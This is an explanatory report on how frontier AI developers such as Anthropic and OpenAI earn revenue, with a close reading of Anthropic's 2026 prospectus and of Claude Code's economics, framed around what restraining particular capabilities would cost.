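# Which capabilities generate frontier AI revenue: coding, enterprise agents and consumer subscriptions

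## How frontier AI developers earn money, and what their revenue figures measure

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. They earn money by selling access to their models to individuals who want a chatbot, to employers, and to other software companies that build products on top of the models. The same model may draft a wedding speech for one customer and run overnight as a coding agent for another. A coding agent is a system that plans, writes, runs and tests software over many steps with little supervision.

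Which capabilities customers pay for matters to AI safety because some safety advocates want certain capabilities developed later or not at all. A developer that agreed would have to delay, limit or withhold something it could build and sell, and this restraint would cost it the revenue it would otherwise have earned. Investors might barely notice the loss if the contested capabilities bring in little money. But if they bring in most of the developer's revenue, restraint would shrink the company, and the advocates would probably need a law or an agreement among rivals to get it.

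Companies do publish revenue figures, but mostly ones that answer other questions. To see why, it helps to start with how they charge.

### Ways of charging

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise offerings and usage-based APIs. Resale through the big cloud companies is a fifth source.

A consumer subscription charges a fixed monthly fee, regardless of how much the subscriber uses the product within the plan's limits. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, the cheapest paid plan (Go) costs $8 a month and the standard plan (Plus) costs $20, according to Lindy's *ChatGPT pricing*, a software vendor's guide. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists the higher-level Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. The more expensive Pro plans mostly provide more usage, and the $500 plan also provides faster service.

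Employers buy a similar product by the seat, one for each employee. A standard ChatGPT Business seat costs $25 a month, or $20 with annual billing. In August 2026 OpenAI added a premium seat with five times the usage for $125 a month, or $100 with annual billing (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Premium seats for ChatGPT Business*).

Software companies usually want the model without the app, so they connect their own programs to it through an interface called an API. They pay by the token, the small piece of text in which models read and write. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable generally available model, lists a price of $8 per million tokens the model reads, $40 per million it writes, and $0.20 per million when it rereads stored text. This metered revenue rises and falls with use. The rate does not depend on the task, so a million tokens of contract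 summaries cost the customer as much as a million tokens of computer code.

The same model is also sold through cloud marketplaces, where customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy other companies' models. The cloud company keeps a share of each sale. Anthropic offers the faster version of Fable 5.2 on Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own platform, at $16 and $80 per million tokens. Google sells its own Gemini models alongside Anthropic's, and SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, says the economics of owning a model are very different from those of distributing one. A cloud company's total AI sales are therefore a poor guide to what its own models earn.

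Advertising is the newest of the five. OpenAI places ads below ChatGPT's answers, and in *Introducing ChatGPT Go* it limited them to the free and Go tiers. Advertisers pay per view or per click. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* recommends a starting bid of at most $3 to $5 a click, but advertisers can pay much less because the winner of OpenAI's second-price auction pays roughly what it takes to beat the next bidder. The largest advertiser account whose spending is public paid $1.72 a click, according to a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze described in Rijo (2026), *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*.

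### Three ways to divide the same revenue

Suppose a bank spends $1,000 in a month on an Anthropic model through Amazon's cloud. Its programmers use $600 of that to write software, its analysts use $300 on spreadsheets and reports, and its call centre uses $100 to draft replies to customers. (The numbers are invented.) There are three ways to classify the money:

| Division | What it sorts by | The bank's $1,000 |
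| --- | --- | --- |
| Channel | The route by which the money arrives | $1,000 cloud marketplace |
| Customer | Who pays | $1,000 business |
| Capability | What the model did for the money | $600 coding, $300 office work, $100 customer service |

The developer can fill in the first two rows from its billing records. The third depends on what the bank's staff used their tokens for, which those records don't show.

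Companies divide their reported revenue in ways that billing makes easy, and almost never by capability. OpenAI lists four income sources, divided mainly by channel and partly by customer. Anthropic's prospectus, which it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, is similar. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the prospectus separates business customers who pay by consumption from individuals who pay by subscription.

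Bundling would make it hard for even a willing company to break down its subscription revenue by capability. On Anthropic's list of plans, every paid individual plan includes ordinary chat, the coding agent Claude Code, add-ins for Microsoft's office software, an agent that works in the Chrome browser, and a science product. The Max plan and the Ultra plan above it also include monthly credits for the metered API. ChatGPT Pro also combines OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with research reports and image creation. If a subscriber pays $100 and spends half the month on code and half on travel plans, nothing in the accounts determines how much of the $100 was for coding.

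The closest that companies come to releasing revenue by capability is releasing a figure for one product. That figure gives the product share, the part of revenue booked under a name such as Claude Code. An advocate of restraint needs the capability share, the part that depends on an ability, whichever product the developer sells it through. The product share can overstate or understate the capability share. Sacra, which researches private companies, notes that add-ons extend Claude Code into documentation, analysis and file creation, so some Claude Code revenue pays for office work. A great deal of coding also goes through the API or an ordinary chat window and isn't counted under Claude Code. Nor does a product share identify the type of customer, since Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* points out that both individuals and enterprises pay for Claude Code.

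Bundling also means that the revenue attributed to a capability can differ from the revenue a developer would lose by withholding it. If a developer removed coding from a $100 plan, some subscribers would stay for the other features, and others would cancel the whole plan. The developer couldn't tell from its earlier revenue records how many would cancel.

### One dollar on two sets of books

Many customers use frontier models through another company's product. For example, a programmer might subscribe to a coding tool whose maker has no frontier model of its own and pays a model developer for API access to one. Cursor, a well-known coding tool, grew while using models it paid for in this way.

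For each dollar of the subscription, the tool's maker books $1 of revenue. When the programmer asks for a change to some code, the tool sends the request and the relevant files to the model, which sends back new code. If the tool's maker spends 60 cents of the dollar on this, the model developer books that 60 cents as revenue too. At Fable 5.2's standard price, 60 cents pays for the model to read 25,000 tokens (20 cents) and write 10,000 tokens (40 cents).

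If a programmer spends $1 on an AI coding tool and the tool's maker spends 60 cents of it on a model developer's tokens, the two companies correctly book a total of $1.60 in revenue. Adding their revenues together therefore overstates the size of the AI coding market, because the 60 cents is counted twice. If the tool's maker buys the tokens through a cloud marketplace that keeps 10 cents, the cloud company books that amount as well, and the total reaches $1.70.

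Which figure to use depends on the question. The $1 the programmer pays measures what customers spend on AI coding. The 60 cents the developer receives is closer to what the developer would lose by withholding the coding ability. The tool's maker would also lose income in that case, and might switch to a rival model. The developer's records don't show that the money came from an individual programmer paying for code, because they list the sale as a business customer's purchase through the API.

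### Recognised revenue and run-rate revenue

Recognised revenue is income that a company has booked in its accounts for a past period. If a business pays $240 in advance for a year of ChatGPT, OpenAI recognises $20 a month as it provides the service. Run-rate revenue scales income from a recent short period up to a year, for example by multiplying one month's income by twelve.

Recognised revenue and run-rate differ widely for a company growing fast. Suppose a company's monthly sales rise by $1 million each month, from $1 million in January to $12 million in December. Its recognised revenue for the year is $78 million, the total customers paid. Its run-rate at the end of December is twelve times $12 million, or $144 million, which is what customers would pay over the next year if every month matched December.

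That condition matters a lot when revenue is metered. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Multiplying the chosen month's revenue also multiplies the effect of any large one-off project or seasonal lull in that month.

Companies also calculate run-rate revenue differently. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of metered sales by 13, multiplies a month of subscriptions by 12, and adds the results, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews (quoted in Willison, 2026). With $10 million of metered sales and $2 million of subscriptions, that comes to $154 million. Other companies annualise recent bookings, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Bookings count a contract when the customer signs it, before the company has provided anything. US accounting rules don't define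 run-rate revenue, so there is no standard to check a company's figure against.

Revenue figures that cover different periods are easy to confuse. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, compared Anthropic's annualized run-rate with a much smaller revenue figure from the press, which was a projection for a single quarter. The site attributed the difference to the share that cloud companies keep, but multiplying the quarterly figure by four closes most of the gap.

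### Gross and net reporting

Revenue figures also differ in how they treat the share kept by cloud companies that act as resellers. When a developer sells through a reseller, it can report gross revenue, which is the full price the customer paid, or net revenue, which is what remains after the reseller's share.

Suppose a customer spends $100 on a model through a cloud marketplace, and the developer keeps $20. A developer that reports gross records $100 of revenue and an $80 expense, while one that reports net records $20 of revenue. Both keep the same amount, but the first appears to have five times the sales. The $20 is realistic, since Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, puts OpenAI's share at about 20 cents for each dollar of tokens that a customer buys through a cloud partner.

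Under accounting rules, whether a company reports a sale gross or net depends on whether it is the principal or the agent. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor interviewed in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says this depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal and reports its cloud sales gross. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal in sales through Microsoft's cloud and reports those net. McKenna thinks two companies with the same business model can reasonably reach different conclusions.

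Net reporting lowers a company's total reported revenue by a much smaller percentage than it lowers the revenue from a single resold sale, because only part of the revenue passes through resellers and their cuts vary. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that a switch to net reporting would lower its revenue by about 6 to 10 percent. Net revenue is usually the better measure of the cost of restraint, because a developer that withdraws a capability would not have kept the cloud company's share anyway.

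### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Filings with regulators are the best evidence of what a company earned, because a prospectus contains audited accounts and a company that misstates them faces legal liability. But Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) warns on its cover that its information "is not complete and may be changed", and that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has not judged whether it is accurate. Filings also lag behind current results. Anthropic filed 26 days after the third quarter ended but did not include that quarter's results, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had to take the revenue figure from Bloomberg.

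The larger problem with filings is what companies may leave out. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, note that the rules would let Anthropic report a customer that accounts for a tenth of its sales without naming that customer. They also counted 999 filings by other organisations that mentioned Anthropic in the first half of 2026 and the weeks after, before Anthropic had published any filings of its own. Those filings contained useful information about what Anthropic spends, but much less about what it earns. Even on spending, a filing could omit Anthropic's name, as when the chipmaker Broadcom named it in a press release about a financing deal but wrote only "a customer" in the matching filing.

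Company statements are reliable for prices and are often the only source for a single product's revenue. But the company chooses which measure to report and when, and it has little reason to announce a run-rate after a bad month.

Leaks to the press are hard to rank as evidence because they vary so much. The journalist Ed Zitron published OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. A leak like that is better evidence of the size of OpenAI's revenue than a press release. Many other leaks come from fundraising material shown to investors, and Patience cautions that such figures may be unaudited internal projections. The leaker also chooses which pages the journalist sees.

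Investor estimates rest on a series of inferences. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, used data on Anthropic's computing to infer Anthropic's gross margin, the part of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. It then calculated the 2030 revenue that would justify the company's valuation. PitchBook acknowledges that no disclosure can confirm the revenue half of that calculation. Some publishers of estimates also have a commercial interest. Augment, for example, runs a marketplace for shares in private companies.

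Surveys and usage data are almost the only evidence of what customers do with the models, but they are the weakest evidence of revenue. People who answer a survey may know which model their team prefers without knowing what it costs, and the sponsor may have a stake in the result. Menlo Ventures, for example, surveys businesses about the AI models they buy and is an investor in Anthropic. Usage data record behaviour directly, but revenue per token varies widely. A million tokens of Fable 5.2 can bring in 20 cents if the model is rereading stored text, or $80 if it is writing in fast mode. Coding could therefore make up half of a developer's tokens but well under or well over half of its revenue.

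## Anthropic's prospectus: who pays and through which channel

No frontier developer has published more about its income than Anthropic did in its prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results. The shares began trading on November 19, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

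### Revenue since 2023

Anthropic began selling its models in 2023 and earned $41 million that year. Revenue rose to $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Each of the first three quarters of 2026 brought in more than all of 2025.

In the quarterly series below, the late 2024 figure comes from Cape Fear Advisors. The figures for the first and last quarters of 2025 were calculated by subtraction from the totals in the filing.

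| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2024 | $197 million | |
| Q1 2025 | $376 million | 91% |
| Q2 2025 | $787 million | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | $1,382 million | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | $2,040 million | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $4,731 million | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11,555 million | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $16,956 million | 47% |

The annual figures for 2023 to 2025 are the most reliable because US securities rules require a company of Anthropic's size to provide audited income statements for its last three full years. The results for 2026 are unaudited.

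*Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) pointed out that the original filing gave third-quarter revenue only as 86 times revenue in the last quarter of 2024. Revenue in that earlier quarter was $197 million, which puts the third quarter at about $16.9 billion, slightly more than the $16.8 billion Bloomberg had reported. The amended filing gave the figure as $16.956 billion.

Growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent in that quarter. Anthropic attributes part of the slowdown to price cuts and contractual discounts, which reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. These explain only a little of the slowdown, because growth would still have been only 52 percent with the $600 million added back. But growth had also dropped to 48 percent at the end of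 2025, just before the two fastest quarters in the series. I would be wary of any forecast based on so few quarters.

### Metered use and subscriptions

In the first nine months of 2026, customers paid Anthropic $26.3 billion through consumption-based billing and $6.9 billion through subscriptions, a split of 79 to 21 percent, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

The 21 percent includes subscriptions bought by businesses as well as by consumers. On Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan, an employer pays $20 a month for each seat and then pays for usage at API rates. A law firm with 20 seats, where each employee uses $180 of tokens a month, would pay $400 in subscriptions and $3,600 for usage each month, all for the same work. Consumers therefore account for less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, unless individuals buy a lot of extra usage beyond their plans.

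The split affects how quickly restraint would cost Anthropic money. Some subscribers would keep a plan that had lost one feature, but the law firm can spend less without canceling anything. If the model can no longer do a task, the firm stops sending that task, and Anthropic's revenue falls the same month.

### Cloud marketplaces

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The share rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese-language summary of a draft prospectus that Reuters obtained. It reached 48 percent, or about $7.8 billion, in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

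Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about $351 million of their 2025 sales of Anthropic's models, or 16 cents per dollar. These fees came to 7.7 percent of Anthropic's gross revenue, within the 6 to 10 percent that Axios reported. If the fees have stayed similar, withholding a capability that earns $1 billion through the usual mix of channels would cost Anthropic about $920 million after fees.

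Marketplaces also make it easier for customers to leave. A company that buys Claude on Google's cloud can switch to Gemini without finding a new supplier. In the draft, Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could influence how they allocate computing capacity and which models they promote. Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing and compete with it.

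### Large and small customers

More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 30, 2026. More than 1,900 of them passed $1 million, and about 250 passed $10 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A year earlier, only 950 customers had reached $100,000 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

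According to Sacra, the 11,900 large customers brought in $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of revenue over those twelve months. About 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest, paying an average of roughly $230 each, slightly less than a year of Anthropic's $20 monthly plan.

About 10,000 of the 11,900 customers spent less than $1 million each, so together they spent less than $10 billion. The 1,900 largest customers must have spent at least $16 billion, about 45 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

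The five largest customers alone accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or some $8.3 billion. Their share fell to 21 percent in the third quarter. No single customer exceeded 10 percent over the nine months, whereas two unnamed customers had each accounted for 12 percent in 2025. (Anthropic evidently doesn't count the marketplaces as customers here, since three companies can't carry 48 percent of revenue without at least one of them exceeding 10 percent.)

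Few of these customers have committed to keep buying. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to recognise, less than its third-quarter revenue. So the loss from withholding a capability could depend on decisions by a fairly small number of companies, most of which could act quickly.

### Net revenue retention

To calculate net revenue retention, companies usually take everyone who was a customer a year ago and divide what that group spends now by what it spent then. Customers who have left count as zero, and customers who have joined since are excluded. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent.

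Here is an invented developer with the same result:

| Customer | Monthly spending a year ago | Monthly spending now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank | $2,000 | $60,000 |
| Software company | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Law firm | $3,000 | $0 |
| Retailer | not yet a customer | $40,000 |

A year ago, the bank, the software company and the law firm together spent $10,000 a month. They now spend $90,000 a month, so retention is 900 percent. The retailer's $40,000 does not affect the retention figure.

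Suppose the bank began with a trial for 10 programmers, each using $200 of tokens a month, and has since extended it to 300 programmers who each use the same amount. Its spending has risen thirtyfold, although no programmer gets more out of the model. If the bank had started with all 300, the three customers together would have spent $68,000 a month a year ago, and retention would be 132 percent. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, attributes Anthropic's 900 percent retention to customers expanding from small starting points.

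Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier. If the retention figure covers all customers, those already paying in September 2025 accounted for nearly three-quarters of the quarter's revenue, and newer customers for the rest.

Retention can't stay this high for long, because repeating it would require Anthropic's current customers to spend more than $150 billion a quarter by September 2027. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), Anthropic says in the prospectus that it does not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates. Lorica also cautions that software developers may be unusual customers. When code gets cheaper, companies may build more software, but an insurer that processes claims faster doesn't get more claims to process.

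### How much revenue comes from new models

More than 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models it had released in the six months before September, according to Lorica. That is at least $13.6 billion. The figure doesn't show how much revenue Anthropic would have lost in the quarter if it had delayed new models by six months.

Suppose a customer spends $100 a month on an old model, then moves to its replacement and spends $120. Anthropic now earns all $120 from the new model, but the new model has added only $20 if the customer would otherwise have kept paying $100 for the old one. Some customers also move for reasons other than capability, since Anthropic introduced some price reductions with new model versions.

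Anthropic could still lose the full $120 if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime and the customer leaves. The cost of delay therefore depends heavily on what rivals do. If every developer waited, Anthropic would lose something like the $20.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because its models were weaker for a time relative to those of OpenAI and others. He cites users' dislike of several versions of Claude Opus and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in those months. If he is right, falling behind slowed Anthropic's growth, but its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. This is one observer's reading of one quarter, though, and Anthropic kept releasing new models throughout, so a developer that stopped releasing them for an extended period could do worse.

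A new model is usually better at many things at once, and the 80 percent covers all of them. A developer that restricted one capability instead of withholding the whole model would therefore keep some of that revenue.

### Customers who broke the rules

Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms.

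This is the closest the filing comes to showing what enforcement costs Anthropic, which gives up future revenue when it cuts such customers off. But the estimate is hard to interpret. It combines violations that matter for safety, such as an attempt to write malware, with commercial ones, such as reselling access without permission. It also includes everything these customers spent, though a company that broke the rules once may have spent most of its money on permitted work. And it leaves out any violators Anthropic hasn't identified.

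### Cash and compute commitments

How much restraint a developer can exercise also depends on its costs. At the end of September, Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion. It had signed agreements to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About half is due before 2031 and most of the rest by 2045. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

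Anthropic owes $69.8 billion of this within twelve months of September 30, more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. It has made these commitments on the assumption that it will keep growing, and it can't easily reverse them. Tully examined seven contracts in the original filing, worth $630 billion in total, and found that 70 percent of the value was non-cancellable.

If Anthropic had withheld a capability that earned 20 percent of its third-quarter revenue, it would have lost about $3.4 billion in revenue and saved perhaps $260 million in marketplace fees. With other costs unchanged, its operating loss would have grown from $567 million to about $3.7 billion.

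In practice, its costs would probably have fallen. Anthropic was short of computing capacity that quarter and spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. With less demand, it could have bought less short-term compute or served other customers instead. That saving will shrink as the long-term contracts take effect, because Anthropic will have to pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it.

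Shareholders have also paid for growth. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. That is about 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. At that price, investors would probably worry less about losing a few percent of current sales than about any sign that restraint would slow growth.

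### What the filing leaves out

Neither Sacra nor Lorica reports a breakdown of revenue by capability from the filing. Lorica notes that customers are moving beyond the API to applications such as Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, but this doesn't show how much they spend on each kind of task.

The gap matters especially for capabilities that worry safety advocates. For example, Anthropic sells a workbench for scientific research, which includes advanced biology, an area where advocates often want limits. Sacra notes that Anthropic has not separately disclosed any commercially significant revenue from scientific research. That revenue could be small, or it could be included in broader revenue figures.

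Even a complete breakdown of sales would miss most of the cost of restraining one capability, the use of AI to do AI research. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to improve AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In the amended filing, Anthropic warns that it may "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, the company is considering whether to require human approval for certain research tasks that its models now perform automatically. No customer pays for the research that Anthropic's models do for the company, but slowing it down would later lead to weaker models and lower sales of everything else.

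## Claude Code: how a coding agent came to earn billions

Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code, come closer than anything else it has published about its income to showing how much one capability earns. In *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) stress that Claude Code runs in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. From there it can access almost anything on the computer, so people also use it for spreadsheets and research.

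### From research preview to $2.5 billion

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and opened it to the general public that May, according to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026). Its run-rate revenue passed $1 billion in November 2025, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. In a February 12, 2026 funding announcement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic put the run-rate at over $2.5 billion, more than double the level at the start of the year. Anthropic said at the time that businesses accounted for more than half of it.

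Weekly users also doubled in those six weeks, so most of the growth came from new users, and spending per user can't have changed much.

| Date | Claude Code run-rate | Anthropic run-rate | Claude Code's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | about $1.25 billion or less | about $9 billion | 14% or less |
| February 2026 | over $2.5 billion | $14 billion | about 18% |

The February figure appears to be the latest Anthropic has published. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 expected to price AI* (2026) still used it in the second quarter and added only that the number was growing. Meanwhile, Anthropic's total run-rate rose to $47 billion in May, according to Willison, and to an estimated $80 billion at the end of October, according to Sacra.

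If Claude Code had kept its 18 percent share, its run-rate would have been about $14 billion by October. It might well be higher, because Claude Code brought in about a quarter of the revenue Anthropic added in the first six weeks of 2026. If that had continued, its run-rate would have reached about $19 billion. Both numbers are rough guesses because they extrapolate six weeks of data over eight months.

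SemiAnalysis sells more detailed estimates by product and customer type. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, credit Claude Code with making Anthropic the clear winner in profiting from AI models. Anthropic instead reported an operating loss of $567 million for that quarter, which is a reason to be careful with such estimates, including those for single products.

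Evidence of use is easier to find than evidence of revenue. In February 2026, O'Laughlin and colleagues reported that Claude Code was writing 4 percent of the public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. They expected the share to exceed 20 percent by the end of the year. However, this measure excludes the private code that most companies pay people to write, and it counts a one-line fix the same as a week's work.

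### Why a coding agent uses so many tokens

Answering a question in a chat window usually takes one call to the model. Fixing a bug can take dozens, because the model can't open a file or run a test by itself. It writes a request, and a program on the programmer's computer carries it out and sends the result back in a new call. Because the model keeps no memory between calls, each new call includes everything so far, such as the instructions, the files already opened and the results of earlier tests.

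Suppose an online shop charges the wrong sales tax on discounted orders, and a programmer asks the agent to fix it. The work might go like this:

1. The model searches the code for the tax calculation and reads the files it finds.
2. It writes a plan, and then a test that reproduces the error.
3. It changes the code and runs all the shop's tests.
4. Two tests fail because the refund system relied on the old calculation. The model reads the error messages, opens more files and tries again.
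5. The tests pass, and the model writes a short summary for the programmer.

Say this takes 50 calls. The first call contains 20,000 tokens of instructions and project notes. In each call the model writes 800 tokens, and the files and test results that come back add another 2,200. (These quantities are invented, but the prices are the current ones for Claude Fable 5.2.)

| What the model does | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
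| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads new text | 167,000 | $8.00 | $1.34 |
| Writes | 40,000 | $40.00 | $1.60 |
| Rereads stored text | 4,508,000 | $0.20 | $0.90 |
| Total | 4,715,000 | | $3.84 |

At the same prices, a chat question with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 2.4 cents, so the bug fix brings in the same revenue as 160 such questions.

Rereading accounts for 96 percent of the tokens but less than a quarter of the cost, because stored text is priced low. At the full reading price, rereading would have cost $36 instead of 90 cents, and few people would use an agent for a bug like this one.

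Longer tasks cost disproportionately more because the model reprocesses a growing history with every call. A task with 100 calls instead of 50 would cost $9.04, well over twice as much. Coding agents can limit this cost by replacing older history with a summary, but the summary may omit a detail needed later.

The example is in line with an outside estimate. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) puts the cost of a representative business task for an agent at about $2.56 on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and $5.83 on the lowest-priced model in its comparison. PitchBook argues that cheap models fail more often, and that each failure takes up an employee's time. The size of the gap depends on what that time is worth, but the reasoning helps explain why programmers pay for the best model available. A developer that held back its best coding model would risk losing that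 premium even if its customers stayed.

Better models can also reduce revenue from a given task. Rijo reports that, according to the prospectus, Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. Customers would have to run about two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same revenue.

### Flat fees and metered bills

Heavy token use increases Anthropic's revenue only when the customer pays per token. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the software developer Simon Willison describes using a tool to estimate that his 30 days of Claude Code use would have cost $1,199.79 at API prices. He had paid $100 for a monthly Max plan, and he considered his use only moderately heavy.

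Willison had assumed that large companies got similar discounts, but found they were paying API prices. A company with 50 programmers who worked as he did would pay about $60,000 a month, compared with $5,000 for 50 individuals with the same habits.

Companies get some discounts. But according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, Anthropic is strict once a customer has used up the tokens it bought, which has given OpenAI a chance to be more flexible.

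Anthropic treats the two kinds of customer differently in its accounts. It excludes individual Pro and Max subscribers from its 900 percent net revenue retention figure, reasoning that a fixed price can't show whether their use is expanding, according to GeekPark's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a Chinese-language analysis of the prospectus.

### Why coding sold first

Coding agents became a large business before agents for law, accounting or marketing did, partly because a computer can check much of the work. A software project usually comes with tests, small programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer, so the agent can find many of its own mistakes before a person reviews the code. AI developers can also use these tests in training, by automatically rewarding a model when its code passes.

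O'Laughlin and colleagues think other office work will follow, because most of it has the same four steps: reading, thinking, writing and verifying. The verifying step is where the comparison looks weakest. A law firm can't run a test suite on a memo, so a lawyer has to read it, and that takes back some of the time the agent saved. (Tests have limits too, since they catch only the errors that someone thought to test for.)

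Programmers also choose many of their own tools. They can install Claude Code in a few minutes and try it on real work without waiting for a purchasing department. According to GeekPark, Anthropic books the cost of serving free users under sales and marketing and acknowledges that free access serves largely to build awareness and habits. GeekPark reads this as a plan to win over developers first and their employers later.

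Many programmers were already used to AI when coding agents arrived. O'Laughlin and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 84 percent of respondents used AI but only 31 percent used coding agents. Many programmers therefore only had to move from one AI tool to a more expensive one. Demand also came from the leadership of large companies. The consulting firm Accenture agreed to train 30,000 staff on Claude, a deal that O'Laughlin and colleagues describe as the largest Claude Code deployment at the time.

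O'Laughlin and colleagues estimate that a typical US knowledge worker costs an employer $350 to $500 a day, and many programmers cost more. A $200 monthly plan costs less than $10 per working day. If it saves a tenth of the time of a worker who costs $400 a day, it saves the employer about four times its price.

The bargain is smaller at API prices. Willison's $1,200 of tokens comes to about $57 per working day, so an employer would need to save about a seventh of a programmer's $400 day to break even. That should still be easy with a tool that can do a morning's work while the programmer does something else, but the expense is large enough for a finance department to question it.

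### Spending per user

The prospectus compares how much different users of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for larger employers, spent in the third quarter of 2026. Some summaries of this comparison are wrong.

According to the main text of GeekPark's article, Claude Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5 percent of those who did spent about 20 times as much, or up to about $1,500 a month. The article's summary leaves out "top 5 percent", which makes it seem that all Claude Code users spend 20 times as much as everyone else. Rijo's summary calls the $75 group "non-coding" users, which is also a little loose, because someone who never opens Claude Code can still ask for code in the chat window.

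So the comparison sets the average of one group against the heaviest users of another, and doesn't show what a typical Claude Code user spends. If five out of 100 Claude Code users spend $1,500 a month each and the other 95 spend $75 each, the average is $146, about twice the figure for people who don't use Claude Code. If the other 95 spend $300 each, the average is $360, about five times the figure for non-users.

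The difference greatly affects estimates of how much revenue comes from coding. Suppose a hypothetical employer has 1,000 people on Claude Enterprise, 200 of whom use Claude Code. The other 800 spend $75 a month each, or $60,000 in total. If the Claude Code users average $146, they account for 33 percent of the employer's bill. If they average $360, they account for 55 percent. Both shares are consistent with Anthropic's disclosures, and a software company with more programmers would have a higher share than either.

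At $3.84 each, $1,500 pays for about 390 bug fixes like the one above, or nearly 20 per working day. A person couldn't watch every step of that many fixes, so users at this level probably run several agents at once or leave them unattended. Some companies also build Claude Code into the automated systems that check and release their software, where it can run without anyone prompting it.

When spending is this concentrated, employers can cut it quickly, and there are signs that some have. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that companies were pushing back on their AI bills. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, told Axios that some open-source models were as good "without the price tag". SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) found that spending by the heaviest AI buyers had peaked in July. Its data came from Ramp, which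 handles payments for more than 85,000 US businesses.

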